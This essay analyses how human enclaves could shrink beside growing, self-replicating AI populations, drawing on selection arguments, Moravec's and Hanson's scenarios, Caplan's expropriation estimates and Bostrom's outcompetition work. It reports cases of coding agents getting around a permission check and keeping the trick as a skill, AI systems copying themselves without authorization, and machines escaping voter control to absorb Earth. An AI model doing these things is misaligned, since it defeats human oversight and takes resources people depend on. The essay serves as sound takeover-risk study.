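# Human Enclaves Beside Growing AI Populations: Selection, Scarce Resources and Property Rules

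## How an enclave could shrink without being attacked

A human enclave is a territory, or a stock of resources, that humans hold while their population and resource use stay roughly constant. An example would be a country that keeps its farms, rivers and power stations as they are while artificial intelligence (AI) systems outside it copy themselves, compete and grow in number. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that most discussion of danger from AI concerns either people who misuse it or systems that seize power abruptly. The argument about enclaves concerns a slower danger, in which competition for land, energy and materials would gradually shrink the enclave even if no AI system ever attacked it.

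An enclave's share of the total falls because the enclave stays the same size while its neighbours grow. A human population that kept expanding, and built power stations as fast as its neighbours did, would be one more competitor, and its share need not fall. Humans who merged with machines, for instance by running as software copies of their own brains, could also multiply at machine speed. They would then face the same competitive pressures as every other population of copies, and after enough rounds the winners might have little in common with the people who started. An enclave avoids that by not growing. In an intermediate case, people live as before but own shares in the firms that are growing outside. Their income rises with the outside economy, which leaves them much better placed than people who have only their territory.

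### The argument in steps

The argument is about AI lineages more than single systems. An AI lineage is a set of AI copies that share inherited traits, such as one model family and its successors. The fates of these copies are partly linked. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that they share weights (the numbers that training produces) and infrastructure, so a single failure can affect all of them at once.

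1. AI systems copy themselves, or people copy them.
2. The copies differ, and later copies resemble the ones they came from.
3. Some of the differences affect how many resources a lineage gathers. Lineages that gather more can run more copies, so they multiply faster and come to make up most of the population.
4. The enclave holds land, energy and raw materials that these lineages could use.
5. So the population outside presses harder and harder on what the enclave holds, and the enclave shrinks.

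None of these steps requires an AI system that dislikes people. But step 5 has a gap, because a neighbour doesn't get a field just by having a use for it. Most of the disagreement about enclaves is about what fills that gap.

### Why land, energy and raw materials

Step 4 specifies physical things because a trained model is a file that can be copied for almost nothing, while each running copy needs chips, electricity, cooling and space. As AI spreads, the price of thinking falls and its physical inputs become the bottleneck. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which entertainment is abundant but necessities are expensive, because AI systems outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials. They add that if AI systems use these resources more efficiently than humans do, there will be economic pressure to move the resources away from human uses.

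Earth has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate, so consumption of its resources cannot grow exponentially forever. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) relies on this limit in discussing why astronomers have found no alien civilizations, and the limit applies just as well to machines. Economists call an input whose supply nobody can increase a fixed factor, and rent is the income its owner collects because it is scarce. Land and incoming sunlight fit the definition of a fixed factor closely. Raw materials fit it less well, since industry can recycle metals and there is far more rock off Earth than anyone could use. For a population that starts on Earth, though, the nearest deposits are likely to be the cheapest, and some of them lie under the enclave.

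Sunlight and land are also, for practical purposes, the same resource. *The Limits to AIs*, a newsletter post, argues that AI systems would get their electricity mostly from solar panels, that humans use land mostly to grow food, and that a given field can't do both at full capacity. The post goes on to describe an Earth covered in silicon that turns all incoming sunlight into power for machines. That outcome is speculative and assumes that the machines stay on Earth, but it is hard to dispute that solar panels and crops compete for the same field.

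### The conditions for selection

Steps 1 to 3 describe selection, in which traits that make their carriers multiply faster become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: individuals must vary, later individuals must tend to resemble earlier ones, and different variants must spread at different rates. These conditions do not require DNA, so they can apply to software.

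AI lineages can easily differ, because companies and armies adapt their systems to different jobs and give them different goals and side-constraints. Hendrycks imagines one firm telling its agent not to break the law, while a less scrupulous firm tells its agent not to get caught breaking it.

AI systems can inherit traits when developers copy weights, reuse training data, or train a new system to imitate an old one. An AI system can also pass on what it picked up after its training, which biological parents mostly cannot do. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, stresses this in a release on what it calls evolvable AI. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives an example of two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check by chance. One uses it once and keeps no trace of it. The other stores the trick as a reusable skill,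 scores well with it and uses it again. Selection can act only on the second agent's shortcut, which a model may inherit if developers later train it on that agent's work.

One AI lineage reproduces more than another when more copies of it run. This may happen because customers prefer it or because it earns enough to pay for its own servers. Hendrycks notes that a system can also spread by merely appearing useful. He suggests that millions or billions of AI generations might pass within one human lifetime, so the pace could far exceed anything in biology.

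The Price equation, a standard result of evolutionary theory, puts the conditions together. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it on the way to a model of his own. Let $z$ be any trait, $f$ the rate at which a type of system reproduces, and a bar the average over the population. Then from one generation to the next

$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, z\right) + \text{average change from parent to offspring},$$

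where the last average gives more weight to parents with more offspring. The covariance is selection proper: it is positive when carriers of the trait reproduce faster than the rest. Suppose that two lineages start out equal in number. One puts its earnings into acquiring more land and doubles each year, while the other does not and grows by half. If both copy themselves perfectly, the acquisitive lineage goes from 50% of the population to 57% in the first year and to about 95% after ten. Nobody has to have wanted that.

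The analogy with biology is weaker for the other term. Mutations in DNA are small and random, whereas an AI system that designs its successor may produce something very different from itself. In Harris's model, where humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, average reproductive success need not rise and can fall towards zero. He recovers the familiar result, convergence on the fastest reproducers that the process can reach, by assuming that reproductive success has an upper bound and that every program has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself. The second claim is still an assumption, but it doesn't seem far-fetched, since files are so easy to copy.

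Something like AI lineages already exists. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and adapt each other's. Reproduction can be very uneven. One IBM model had eighteen direct descendants, only two of which had descendants of their own, yet the tree reached 147 models across five generations. Models from the same family resembled one another more than random pairs did. Siblings, however, were more alike than parent and child, which suggests that changes come fast and tend in the same direction. These findings support little in the enclave argument beyond inheritance. The study measured resemblance in the models' descriptions, such as licence, language and task, and people chose which models to adapt.

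Selection can occur even when humans do the choosing, as it does in dog breeding. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, distinguish "breeder" settings, in which humans control the process, from open "ecosystem" settings. Writers disagree about how close AI is to an ecosystem setting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization, but the philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks they overstate how close the danger is. *The Selfish Machine*, which is also sceptical, accepts that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

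### Relative loss and absolute loss

If the argument is right up to step 4, what has the enclave lost? Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, and the same distinction applies to territory. The enclave suffers a relative loss if its share of all resources falls while its own holdings stay the same, and an absolute loss if its own land, energy, materials or habitability declines.

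Take an enclave that holds half of all resources and stays constant, while the other half doubles every year. After $t$ years the enclave's share is

$$\frac{1}{1+2^t}.$$

The enclave's share is a third after one year, about 3% after five and about 0.1% after ten. Over the same ten years, the enclave loses no land or electricity. Its inhabitants may well be richer than before if they trade with their neighbours, and the falling share does not by itself leave anyone hungry. Kulveit and colleagues would still count this as a serious loss, because humans would no longer have much say in what the economy is for.

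The example tacitly assumes that the outside half has room to grow. By the tenth year, total resources are more than five hundred times what they were at the start. Factories and computers might multiply like that for a while, but a planet's land area cannot. If the total were fixed from the beginning, the outside half could double only once, by absorbing the entire enclave. So the danger from growth depends on how much unclaimed room is left, and a population that doubles yearly uses it up quickly.

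This also affects how strongly selection would work against lineages that leave the enclave alone. Such a lineage gives up only what it could have gained by taking the enclave. In the tenth year of the example, everything the enclave owns equals about twelve hours of growth outside it, so that gain is small. Once growth outside reaches a physical ceiling, taking the enclave's holdings becomes one of the few gains still available. By then the enclave has a thousandth of the world's resources to defend itself or pay for protection.

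### Four routes from one to the other

Growth outside an enclave reduces the enclave's share of the total, but it can shrink the enclave itself only by taking something away from it. Four possible mechanisms come up repeatedly: prices, law and taxation, physical side effects, and seizure.

An enclave could shrink through rising prices, because humans and machines bid for the same inputs. Take a household with an income of 100 that spends 30 on food and energy. If the price of these doubles twice and the income stays the same, the bill is 120 and the household cannot pay it, although no one has taken anything from it. Kulveit and colleagues add that suppliers may stop making goods for humans once selling to machines is more profitable, so that some necessities disappear from the market. Korinek and Stiglitz have worked out the economics in a formal model. A family that owns its farm, however,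 can go on eating from it whatever land costs, and if it leases out a field it collects the higher rent. Rising prices therefore hurt an enclave to the extent that it has to buy things from outside, or that its members sell their land one by one.

Even an owner who never buys or sells land can lose it through taxation or changes in the law. A farm that earns 5 a year and has a market value of 100 can pay an annual property tax of 1% of that value. If demand from machines raises the value tenfold, the tax rises to 10 and the farm cannot cover it, even if the law stays the same. Legislators may also change the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which has less need to respond to its citizens. Owners who produce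 little would then have little political support when someone proposes a more productive use for their land.

An enclave could keep its borders and all its land, with no change in law, and still become less habitable because of the physical side effects of activity outside it. Pollution that poisons people may not harm machines. Solar collectors in orbit could reduce the sunlight that reaches the ground. All energy use ends as waste heat, which a planet can shed only by radiating it to space, so enough industry anywhere on Earth would also warm the enclave. Owning its land would not protect the enclave from these effects unless it also had a right to limit what its neighbours do on theirs.

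In the simplest case, someone seizes the enclave's resources by force. This overlaps with the legal route, because property can be taken from its owner (expropriated) by force or by a change of law.

The routes differ in how much ill will they require. Prices and side effects require none, because the harm is a by-product of buyers wanting electricity and factories shedding heat. A change in the law requires a decision, but the people or systems that make it may be pursuing revenue or efficiency without considering the enclave. Seizure requires someone to act against the holder on purpose, though the motive can still be indifference. To show that harm doesn't require malice, Hendrycks gives the example of lions, which kill the cubs of rival males because the behaviour spreads their own genes.

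In practice, the routes would probably operate together, as they do in a scenario that *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) presents as plausible but not inevitable. Robots gain legal rights, join the workforce as persons in 2030, and soon make up most of the world's producers and consumers. Humans become a minority of voters. In region after region, covering fields with solar panels becomes more profitable than farming them, so food runs short. Pollution that is harmless to machines also rises in some places. Some humans protest violently, and the machines kill them. Most of the rest starve within a few years, although nobody set out to exterminate humanity.

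The scenario is a story and contains no estimate of how likely any step is. Critch and Tsimerman also do not explain who owned the farmland or on what terms it changed hands, although that is the transaction that matters most for an enclave. Farmers who own their fields might lose them by selling, by falling behind on a tax or by eviction. A ban on sales to outsiders would prevent only the first of these.

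## Retired humans beside a machine economy: Moravec and Hanson

Two older scenarios are more explicit than Critch and Tsimerman's about who owns what. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote his in the 1990s, and the economist Robin Hanson published his in 2016. In both, machines come to do almost every job better than people, and people retire in comfort on what the machines produce. Moravec's retired humans tax robot firms, while those in Hanson's scenario own shares, bonds and land. Moravec's scenario continues until machines absorb the Earth, but Hanson's ends after a year or two, when the humans are still rich.

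### Pensions paid by robot firms

Moravec worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute and expected robots to match human reasoning between 2030 and 2040. He described what would come next in two overlapping essays, *The Age of Robots* (1993) and *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995).

In Moravec's scenario, robots first take over farming and manufacturing, while people earn a living by serving and amusing one another. He thinks people would run out of money under this arrangement. A hairdresser today can buy bread because farmers and factory workers pay for haircuts, but robots don't need haircuts. Money would flow to the robot firms and come back only through the few people who own them. Moravec doubts that a majority with votes and plenty of free time would put up with hereditary owners for long. He mentions one remedy proposed by James Albus, a US government automation expert, which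 is to give every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries. Moravec develops another, in which the government taxes robot firms, pays the money out as pensions and gradually lowers the retirement age towards birth.

In Moravec's scenario, human welfare by about 2050 depends on political control of the firms. Robots cannot vote, and protecting the pensions becomes the voters' main job. Moravec would build corporate law, perhaps all of it, into the firms' motives so that they have no desire to cheat. Other built-in clauses would make law-abiding firms act together against a rogue one and break up any firm that grew too large. He sees limits to this control. Communities that tax too heavily will drive firms away, and firms competing for human customers will learn to steer them with subtle cues, as adults redirect toddlers. Moravec passes over this steering quickly, although it would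 leave voters with little control over the firms.

People who want to turn themselves into something far more powerful must give up their legal standing as humans, their pension and their right to live on Earth. They receive enough money to set up a homestead in space. This rule keeps unlimited growth off Earth, which makes Earth a human enclave almost by definition.

Robot firms also move into space. They pay high taxes on large or dangerous plants on Earth, but they need huge research projects to keep inventing things for jaded human customers. A small "seed" colony can land on an asteroid and use local material and sunlight to build a facility of almost any size. As long as a parent company on Earth runs the colony, human voters still control it indirectly. Moravec told Charles Platt in the *Wired* interview *Superhumanism* (1995) that if the parent went bankrupt, the colony would be "self-sustaining,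 superintelligent wildlife".

The built-in laws would not restrain such a division for long. They concern dealings with humans and tax offices, which are rare on an asteroid, and the division keeps redesigning itself with no voters to oversee the changes. Moravec calls the orphaned divisions and the emigrated ex-humans "Exes". Exes that fall behind risk being absorbed by their neighbours. He imagines that each Ex might keep a "constitution" of basic design principles that it rarely alters while it changes everything else, so that selection would act on the constitutions.

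Moravec gives a reason to expect decency among Exes. They live indefinitely and remember billions of past dealings, so a trustworthy Ex finds partners far more easily than a cheat does. But a reputation for keeping bargains mainly protects those with something to trade. Retired humans on Earth buy from robot firms with money taxed from those same firms, so an Ex that owes no tax has little reason to want them as customers.

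The law-abiding firms' duty to suppress outlaws might extend to protecting Earth. However, the restrictions that make these firms safe for humans also slow their development, while the Exes develop without restriction. When the Exes reach Earth and begin to convert its matter, its defenders are helpless. Moravec allows that the resulting minds may simulate Earth and its people. He told Platt that humanity would not "last long under these conditions" but that the takeover would be "swift and painless". He did not consider this a demise, because he regarded the robots as humanity's children.

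In Moravec's scenario, humans lose the Earth to parties that seize it without malice. Human policy contributes to the loss, because the taxes and safety rules that protect the enclave also push the fastest growth to a place where neither applies. Requiring every firm to name a successor for its space divisions would deal with bankruptcy but not with the ex-humans, whom voters have deliberately released from all law. When Platt remarked that the system seemed fundamentally unstable, Moravec agreed and said that everything would depend on how people crafted the machines and the corporate laws.

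### Competition once the frontier has shrunk

Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) partly explains why the Exes would want the Earth when there is so much empty space farther out. He argues that as machines spread, undeveloped frontier makes up a shrinking fraction of their territory, and success in competition increasingly depends on making better use of matter that somebody already occupies.

He gives no formula, but the geometry supports him. If the machines' territory is a sphere of radius $r$ and the frontier is an outer shell of thickness $d$, then for large $r$ the frontier makes up a fraction of about

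$$\frac{3d}{r}$$

of the whole. A shell one light year thick accounts for 27% of a sphere with a radius of ten light years, but for only 0.3% of one with a radius of a thousand. Nearly everyone then has neighbours on all sides and can grow only by refining what they have or by taking what a neighbour has.

Moravec thinks refinement could go very far. He puts the solar system at about $10^{56}$ atoms and estimates that a human mind, with a simulated body and surroundings, would need about $10^{18}$ bits of storage. If every hundred atoms held one bit, the solar system could store $10^{36}$ such people. The figures are rough guesses, and storing a mind is much easier than running it, but even a large error would leave an enormous number.

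Technology that lets the same matter support more minds affects an enclave in two opposite ways. A wheat field feeds the same number of people every year, while the number of minds its matter could support keeps rising, so leaving the field alone means forgoing more and more minds. But an owner who can double the output of its own matter gains as much as if it had doubled its territory, without having to fight anyone. Earth makes up about three millionths of the solar system's mass. Even excluding the sun, which holds nearly all of that mass, Earth would add only about 0.2% to the holdings of someone who had all the other planets. A single owner on that scale would lose little by sparing it. A small competitor next to Earth, hemmed in on its other sides, would have much more to gain relative to its holdings, and in a large population one such competitor would be enough to threaten the enclave.

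In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec argues that humans could not escape the competition by moving into the computers. Every mind there has to earn its memory and processing time, and a human mind needs a simulated body and world that its rivals can do without. He compares it to a diver in a heavy suit among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, it would replace one part after another with something more efficient, until in his view it was no longer human. Notes from a NASA workshop, which accompany the essay, record a bargain he considered, in which machines take all of Earth's raw materials and give people an improved synthetic environment in exchange. If competition continued inside that environment, the same problem would return. He also suggested a gentler alternative, in which pockets of humanity survive among the machines.

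Workshop participants questioned whether minds so far beyond ours, and practically immortal, would keep competing. According to the notes, Moravec assumed that they would retain a competitive drive because they began as products designed to dominate markets. If that were the only reason, designers could leave the drive out. His later essay gives a better reason to expect competition: selection among constitutions, which requires only that some Exes compete and that the rest cannot stop them.

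### Hanson's em economy

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a much less remote future than Moravec's. An em is a computer emulation of a particular human brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain, record its cells and connections, and build a model that responds to inputs much as the original would. Hanson assumes that ems arrive within roughly a century and uses standard economics, engineering and social science to work out how they would live.

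Many billions of ems, perhaps trillions, live in a few tall, hot cities. Computer hardware fills about half the volume, and pipes for cooling and transport fill the rest. Most ems are copies of about a thousand people who proved best suited to em jobs, and a typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human. At that speed a six-month flight to another planet would feel like five hundred years, so Hanson expects the em economy to stay on Earth. Humans live far from the cities, and most enjoy a comfortable retirement on their investments.

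Hanson's ems earn barely enough to exist. If an em's wage exceeds the cost of its hardware, energy and cooling, someone can profit by running another copy, and the extra copies push wages down until that profit is gone. Ems still have pleasant virtual surroundings, since these cost little, but most work at least half of their waking hours.

For most of the book, Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every month, mainly because the em population grows. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), a colleague and critic of Hanson's, quotes his two arguments for a rate of this order. The first is that existing 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days, so if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. The second, which Hanson calls a weak clue, is that growth sped up by a large factor when farming replaced foraging, and again when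 industry replaced farming. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month. The first argument shows that machines can be copied quickly once all the parts and materials are at hand, but not how quickly mines, power stations and building sites could keep up.

Much of this output never reaches a human. When a reader of Caplan's review asked what the ems were producing and for whom, Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to survive, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling and communication. In Moravec's scenario, robot firms have to please human customers to pay their taxes, but Hanson's ems can keep making things for other ems, so the humans have ownership but little influence as buyers.

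Ordinary humans originally own everything from which the em economy grows. Hanson hopes that the legal and financial systems humans share with ems will protect human property. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says that the ems gather in a few cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans "at least for a while". He estimates that the em era will last perhaps a year or two and does not claim to know what follows.

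"A while" could be short. If em cities at first covered a ten-thousandth of the world's land and their area doubled every month along with the economy, they would cover all of it in a little over thirteen months. The cities could delay this by building upwards and packing more computing into each cubic metre. But two years of monthly doubling would multiply output about 17 million times, and nearly all of that increase would have to come from greater density. A reader of Hanson's blog post *Caplan on Age of Em* calculated that an economy doubling monthly could surround the sun with solar collectors in about two years.

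Humans who own nothing are in danger from the start, because few can earn a wage in competition with ems except by serving other humans. In a passage that Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson writes that people without assets, charity, government transfers or a talent for theft "are likely to starve". He points out that redistribution would be easier than it is today, because taxing retired people doesn't discourage them from working. It would still need enough votes to pass. He told MIT IDE that the change could take as little as five years once it began, and that people should therefore get assets or insurance beforehand.

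Caplan summed up this kind of future as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon, an economist, expected growing abundance, while Thomas Malthus thought population growth would keep most people poor. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* objected that the abundance would go to capital and the poverty to labour. That seems right, and it means that a human without capital would be poor too. An enclave would need to ensure that each member, or some common fund, held a claim on the growth outside.

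### The investor's arithmetic

Humans can own part of the growing economy outside and still see their share of it shrink. Hanson, in a prediction that Caplan also quotes, expects human wealth to grow rapidly but become a small fraction of the total, because humans choose worse investments than ems and consume more of what they earn.

Consumption alone is enough to produce this result. Suppose that human owners and their rivals earn the same yearly return $r$. The humans spend 2% of their wealth each year and the rivals reinvest everything. Human wealth $H$ then grows at a rate of $r - 0.02$ and the rivals' wealth $R$ at a rate of $r$, so that after $t$ years

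$$\frac{H(t)}{R(t)} = \frac{H(0)}{R(0)}\, e^{-0.02t}.$$

The ratio halves about every 35 years, whatever the return is. Once the human share of the total is small, it halves at nearly the same rate.

Suppose that the return is 5% and that each side starts with 100:

| Years | Human wealth | Rivals' wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 35 | 286 | 575 | 33% |
| 70 | 817 | 3,312 | 20% |
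| 350 | 3.6 million | 4 billion | 0.1% |

The humans' loss is only relative, and they end up 36,000 times as rich as when they started. If their return were below 2%, their wealth would shrink as well. Their smaller share of total wealth would also matter if they ever needed to buy land. When a fixed amount of land is for sale and its price rises with total wealth, the amount a buyer can afford depends on the buyer's share. The humans in the table could therefore buy far less land in year 350 than in year 0, though far more computers.

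The 2% matters too. An enclave whose use of resources stays constant might spend 2 a year for ever instead of 2% of a growing fortune. With a return of 5%, its wealth would then be

$$H(t) = 40 + 60\,e^{0.05t}$$

while the rivals had $100\,e^{0.05t}$. Its share would fall from 50% towards 37.5% and stop there. Frugal owners can keep up with rivals who consume nothing, then, provided that the things they buy do not become dearer. If food and energy rise in price as fast as total wealth, constant use means ever-higher spending and the share keeps falling.

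Equal returns are a further assumption. Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that where capital needs human labour, each additional saver slightly lowers the return for every other owner, because extra tools add little without extra workers to use them. Rivals who reinvest everything could therefore reduce the humans' income as well as their share. The effect should be weaker in an em economy, which can produce more workers as well as more tools.

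If the economy doubles every month, humans who spend 2% of their wealth per calendar year lose only about 4% of their position relative to the rivals over a two-year era. But people whose income doubles every month may spend more than that, and Hanson's own remark concerns the fraction of investment income that they spend. If they spend a tenth of that income, their wealth doubles 21.6 times in two years while the rivals' doubles 24 times, and their relative position falls to 19% of what it was. The same would happen if they spent nothing but, through inattention, held investments that grew a tenth more slowly. In either case, the humans would still be about three million times richer than before.

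An economy that doubles every month would double twenty-four times in two years. At today's growth of roughly 3% a year, world output takes about 23 years to double, so the same growth would take about five and a half centuries. Few families, companies or land titles have lasted that long. Human institutions would be slow in comparison. If a human court took six months to hear an appeal about a field, the economy would have grown 64-fold by the time it ruled. An investor who reviewed a portfolio once a year would find that the economy had grown about four thousandfold since the last review.

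### Caplan's criticism and Hanson's reply

Caplan thinks it odd to call Hanson's humans marginal. He says that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, nobody would call them marginalized just because they were outnumbered and sat on no boards. On this view, people who own the firms lose nothing when their share of the work falls.

He doubts, though, that their ownership would last. Ems live through millennia while humans live through a year. If each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, Caplan calculates, the chance per human year is around 40%. The formula behind this is

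$$1 - 0.995^{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of em generations in a calendar year. To reach 40%, $n$ has to be about a hundred. For ems that run a thousand times as fast as humans, that allows only ten years per generation. With a more usual 25 years, there are forty generations in a calendar year and the risk is about 18%, or 33% over two years. This is lower than Caplan's figure but hardly reassuring to a pensioner.

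The 0.5% is illustrative, and the formula treats each generation as an independent draw. A long peace might make expropriation harder to contemplate, but Caplan expects the opposite. In a short summary of his criticisms, he predicts that within a few of their own generations the ems would develop a separate identity, and would then outnumber a rich group that contributes nothing to the economy.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that Caplan had read more reassurance into the book than it offers. Hanson had called a peaceful retirement "a reasonable hope" and said he could tell little about what would happen after the first year or two. In a second post, Caplan (2016) answered that he was not asking for guarantees. His argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out one year into the em era, and he wanted to know whether it was wrong and why. (At 40% a year, the cumulative risk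 of extinction passes 50% only in the second year.) Hanson's reply does not refute the calculation. To do so, he would have to show that the risk per generation is far below 0.5%, or that the risk depends on calendar time. The second seems hard to argue, since the ems would debate and decide on an expropriation at their own speed.

The two economists also disagree about growth. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate, because zoning, natural resources and every task that ems did badly would slow growth. Hanson answers that people overcame similar obstacles to farming and industry. Caplan objects that monthly doubling requires overcoming such obstacles faster and faster. His argument is stronger where physical resources are concerned, because each doubling needs as much new capacity as all the earlier ones combined. But slower growth would not solve the expropriation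 problem for Hanson's humans. That problem depends on how fast ems think, and if the em era lasted decades instead of two years, many more generations of ems would have the chance to expropriate them.

Caplan himself isn't worried, because he expects humans to copy the brains of humble workaholics, which would make ems docile. Caplan (2016) adds that most people, and therefore most legal systems, would not regard ems as human, so a large majority of ems would in effect be slaves. In his scenario, ems own nothing and humans keep all the wealth, however impatient or incompetent those humans are.

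In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson replies that employers would copy the most productive people, and that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He says that he cites dozens of articles on work productivity, none of which favours robot-like workers or tortured slaves, and that Caplan cites no such articles. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he adds that he read up on the economics of slavery and still found no rationale for Caplan's claim. Caplan answers that the productivity research covers workers who are free to quit, and gives the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did complex work quickly under threat of death. That is a single case, but he is right that we can learn little about workers who can't leave from evidence about free workers.

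If Caplan is right that ems would be docile, humanity as a whole keeps everything, but a particular enclave might not. Some humans would live on their dividends while others reinvested all of theirs in additional obedient ems, and the arithmetic of the 2% would then apply between those two groups. Docile ems would also seize property if their owners ordered them to.

### Why the endings differ

The two accounts differ partly because they stop at different points. Moravec labels his last stage "2100 and beyond" and follows it until the expansion reaches Earth. Hanson covers a year or two and declines to guess what follows. When he does mention the distant future, he is not much more cheerful than Moravec. He expects our descendants eventually to live near subsistence unless a government spanning the universe regulates strongly, and a population of idle landlords would be a striking exception.

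Moravec and Hanson also put the machine economy's growth in different places. Moravec's humans push it off the planet, beyond the reach of their laws. Their income depends on their votes, which have value only where firms obey the laws that voters make. Hanson's ems stay on Earth because they think too fast to travel. They run their own affairs through the same courts and markets that record what humans own, so the humans' property titles hold for as long as the ems want those courts to work. In neither case could the humans use force to collect what they are owed.

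The last difference is in the machines themselves. Ems are copies of people, and Hanson assumes that almost all of them have a psychology near the human range, so he can suppose that they will have retirees of their own and some feeling for the humans they came from. Moravec's Exes redesign themselves repeatedly until little of their origin is left. Hanson can leave out such changes because the period he describes is so short in calendar time. But his ems experience several millennia in that period, under strong competition, and some of them are engineers who could try to redesign themselves too.

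## The argument from natural selection: Bostrom, Hendrycks and their critics

Hanson's account ends before his ems have changed much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) asks in *The Future of Human Evolution* what such minds might become if they kept competing and redesigning themselves indefinitely. He wrote the paper to undermine what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will go on producing better forms of life because it has done so until now. He points out that observers would find a long record of progress behind them even if life failed early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, because nobody is around to observe the failures. The record is therefore poor evidence that progress was bound to happen, let alone that it will continue. Bostrom claims only that nobody has a good reason to rule out his two scenarios, not that either will happen.

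### Minds that keep only what pays

In "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads (Bostrom's word for ems) begin to outsource their mental skills. An upload that needs arithmetic only when it does its accounts can rent an arithmetic module. Later it rents language, and eventually it pays certified modules to run its personal life. Modules that meet a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so they spread. An upload that insists on keeping all its own faculties is inefficient, like someone who knits their own cardigans, and it loses business to more efficient rivals. The result could be an immensely rich economy with no conscious beings in it. Bostrom concedes that modules might have to fit together so closely that the most efficient bundle is about the size of a human mind, in which case minds like ours could survive.

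In Bostrom's "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except dull, intense work, because humour, friendship and sport no longer help anyone to multiply. Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as ways of showing off, although animals and people have always used costly displays, such as the peacock's tail, to prove hidden qualities. Much display serves to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying don't need mates. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, just as lenders today prefer bank statements to expensive watches.

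Bostrom calls agents eudaemonic if they are conscious and still do things for enjoyment. To see why competition displaces them, suppose that an upload earns 100 a year by working all the time and that its hardware costs 90 to rent. As in Hanson's em economy, copying continues until the profit of 10 is gone, so if wages stay the same, the rent rises to 100. An upload that spends a tenth of its time on music earns only 90 and can no longer pay the rent, even though it is as good at its job as before and nobody has attacked it.

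New territory would not relieve the pressure for long. Bostrom notes that even colonists spreading in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources far more slowly than a freely copying population can grow. The volume they hold grows eightfold each time their travel time doubles, whereas a population that doubles every year grows eightfold every three years.

The music lover in the example loses its hardware because it rents. If it owned the hardware, it could go on playing regardless of the rent.

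### What ownership protects

Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which eudaemonic agents could be "outcompeted". Faster-growing agents may acquire their resources until the eudaemonic agents die out. Or the eudaemonic agents may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of all wealth keeps falling. An enclave would suffer an absolute loss in the first case and a relative loss in the second.

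In a footnote, Bostrom allows that strict enforcement of property rights might confine the eudaemonic agents' losses to resources they never owned. They might even claim some new territory before more efficient colonists took the rest. In the main text he is less hopeful and questions whether they could prevent expropriation in the long run. Powerful groups could rob them openly, in one coup or in many small assaults, or persuade governments to pass laws that favour the powerful. Theft might go in both directions, but he expects the more productive side to gain more than it loses.

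Over a long period, some eudaemonic agents or their descendants may also come to prefer growth, and they would presumably use their property to pursue it. In an enclave, for example, a farmer's granddaughter might sell the field. Bostrom adds a free-rider problem. A million people may all want lives worth living to exist in the distant future, but each can see that one contribution makes no difference, so they spend their money on something else.

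Bostrom isn't sure that the less efficient kind would die out if property rights broke down altogether and everyone fought over resources, though an ecologist might expect it. Unlike plants, intelligent agents can form alliances, and some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side. If advanced minds could prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, for example by letting others scan them, the winners could never turn on their weaker partners. Humans could benefit from such a guarantee without being scanned themselves, as long as their allies could give it. But humans would have to join early, while they still had something to offer.

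Bostrom would call the outcome a disaster even if property rights held perfectly, because joyless machines would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. That is a loss of opportunity, and an enclave that kept all its farms and rivers would not have lost anything it owned. The footnote therefore matters more to the enclave's survival than his verdict on the future as a whole.

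### Changing what selection rewards

Bostrom thinks that trying to stop the process by preventing growth-maximizing variants from arising is hopeless as a main strategy, because some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up their leisure, and those copies would come to dominate. He prefers to change which traits help their carriers multiply. A government could, for instance, tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that keep their own faculties. It would not have to get rid of efficient machines. Robots with no feelings could own property and still be good for everyone else if they increased total wealth and left the eudaemonic agents enough to live on.

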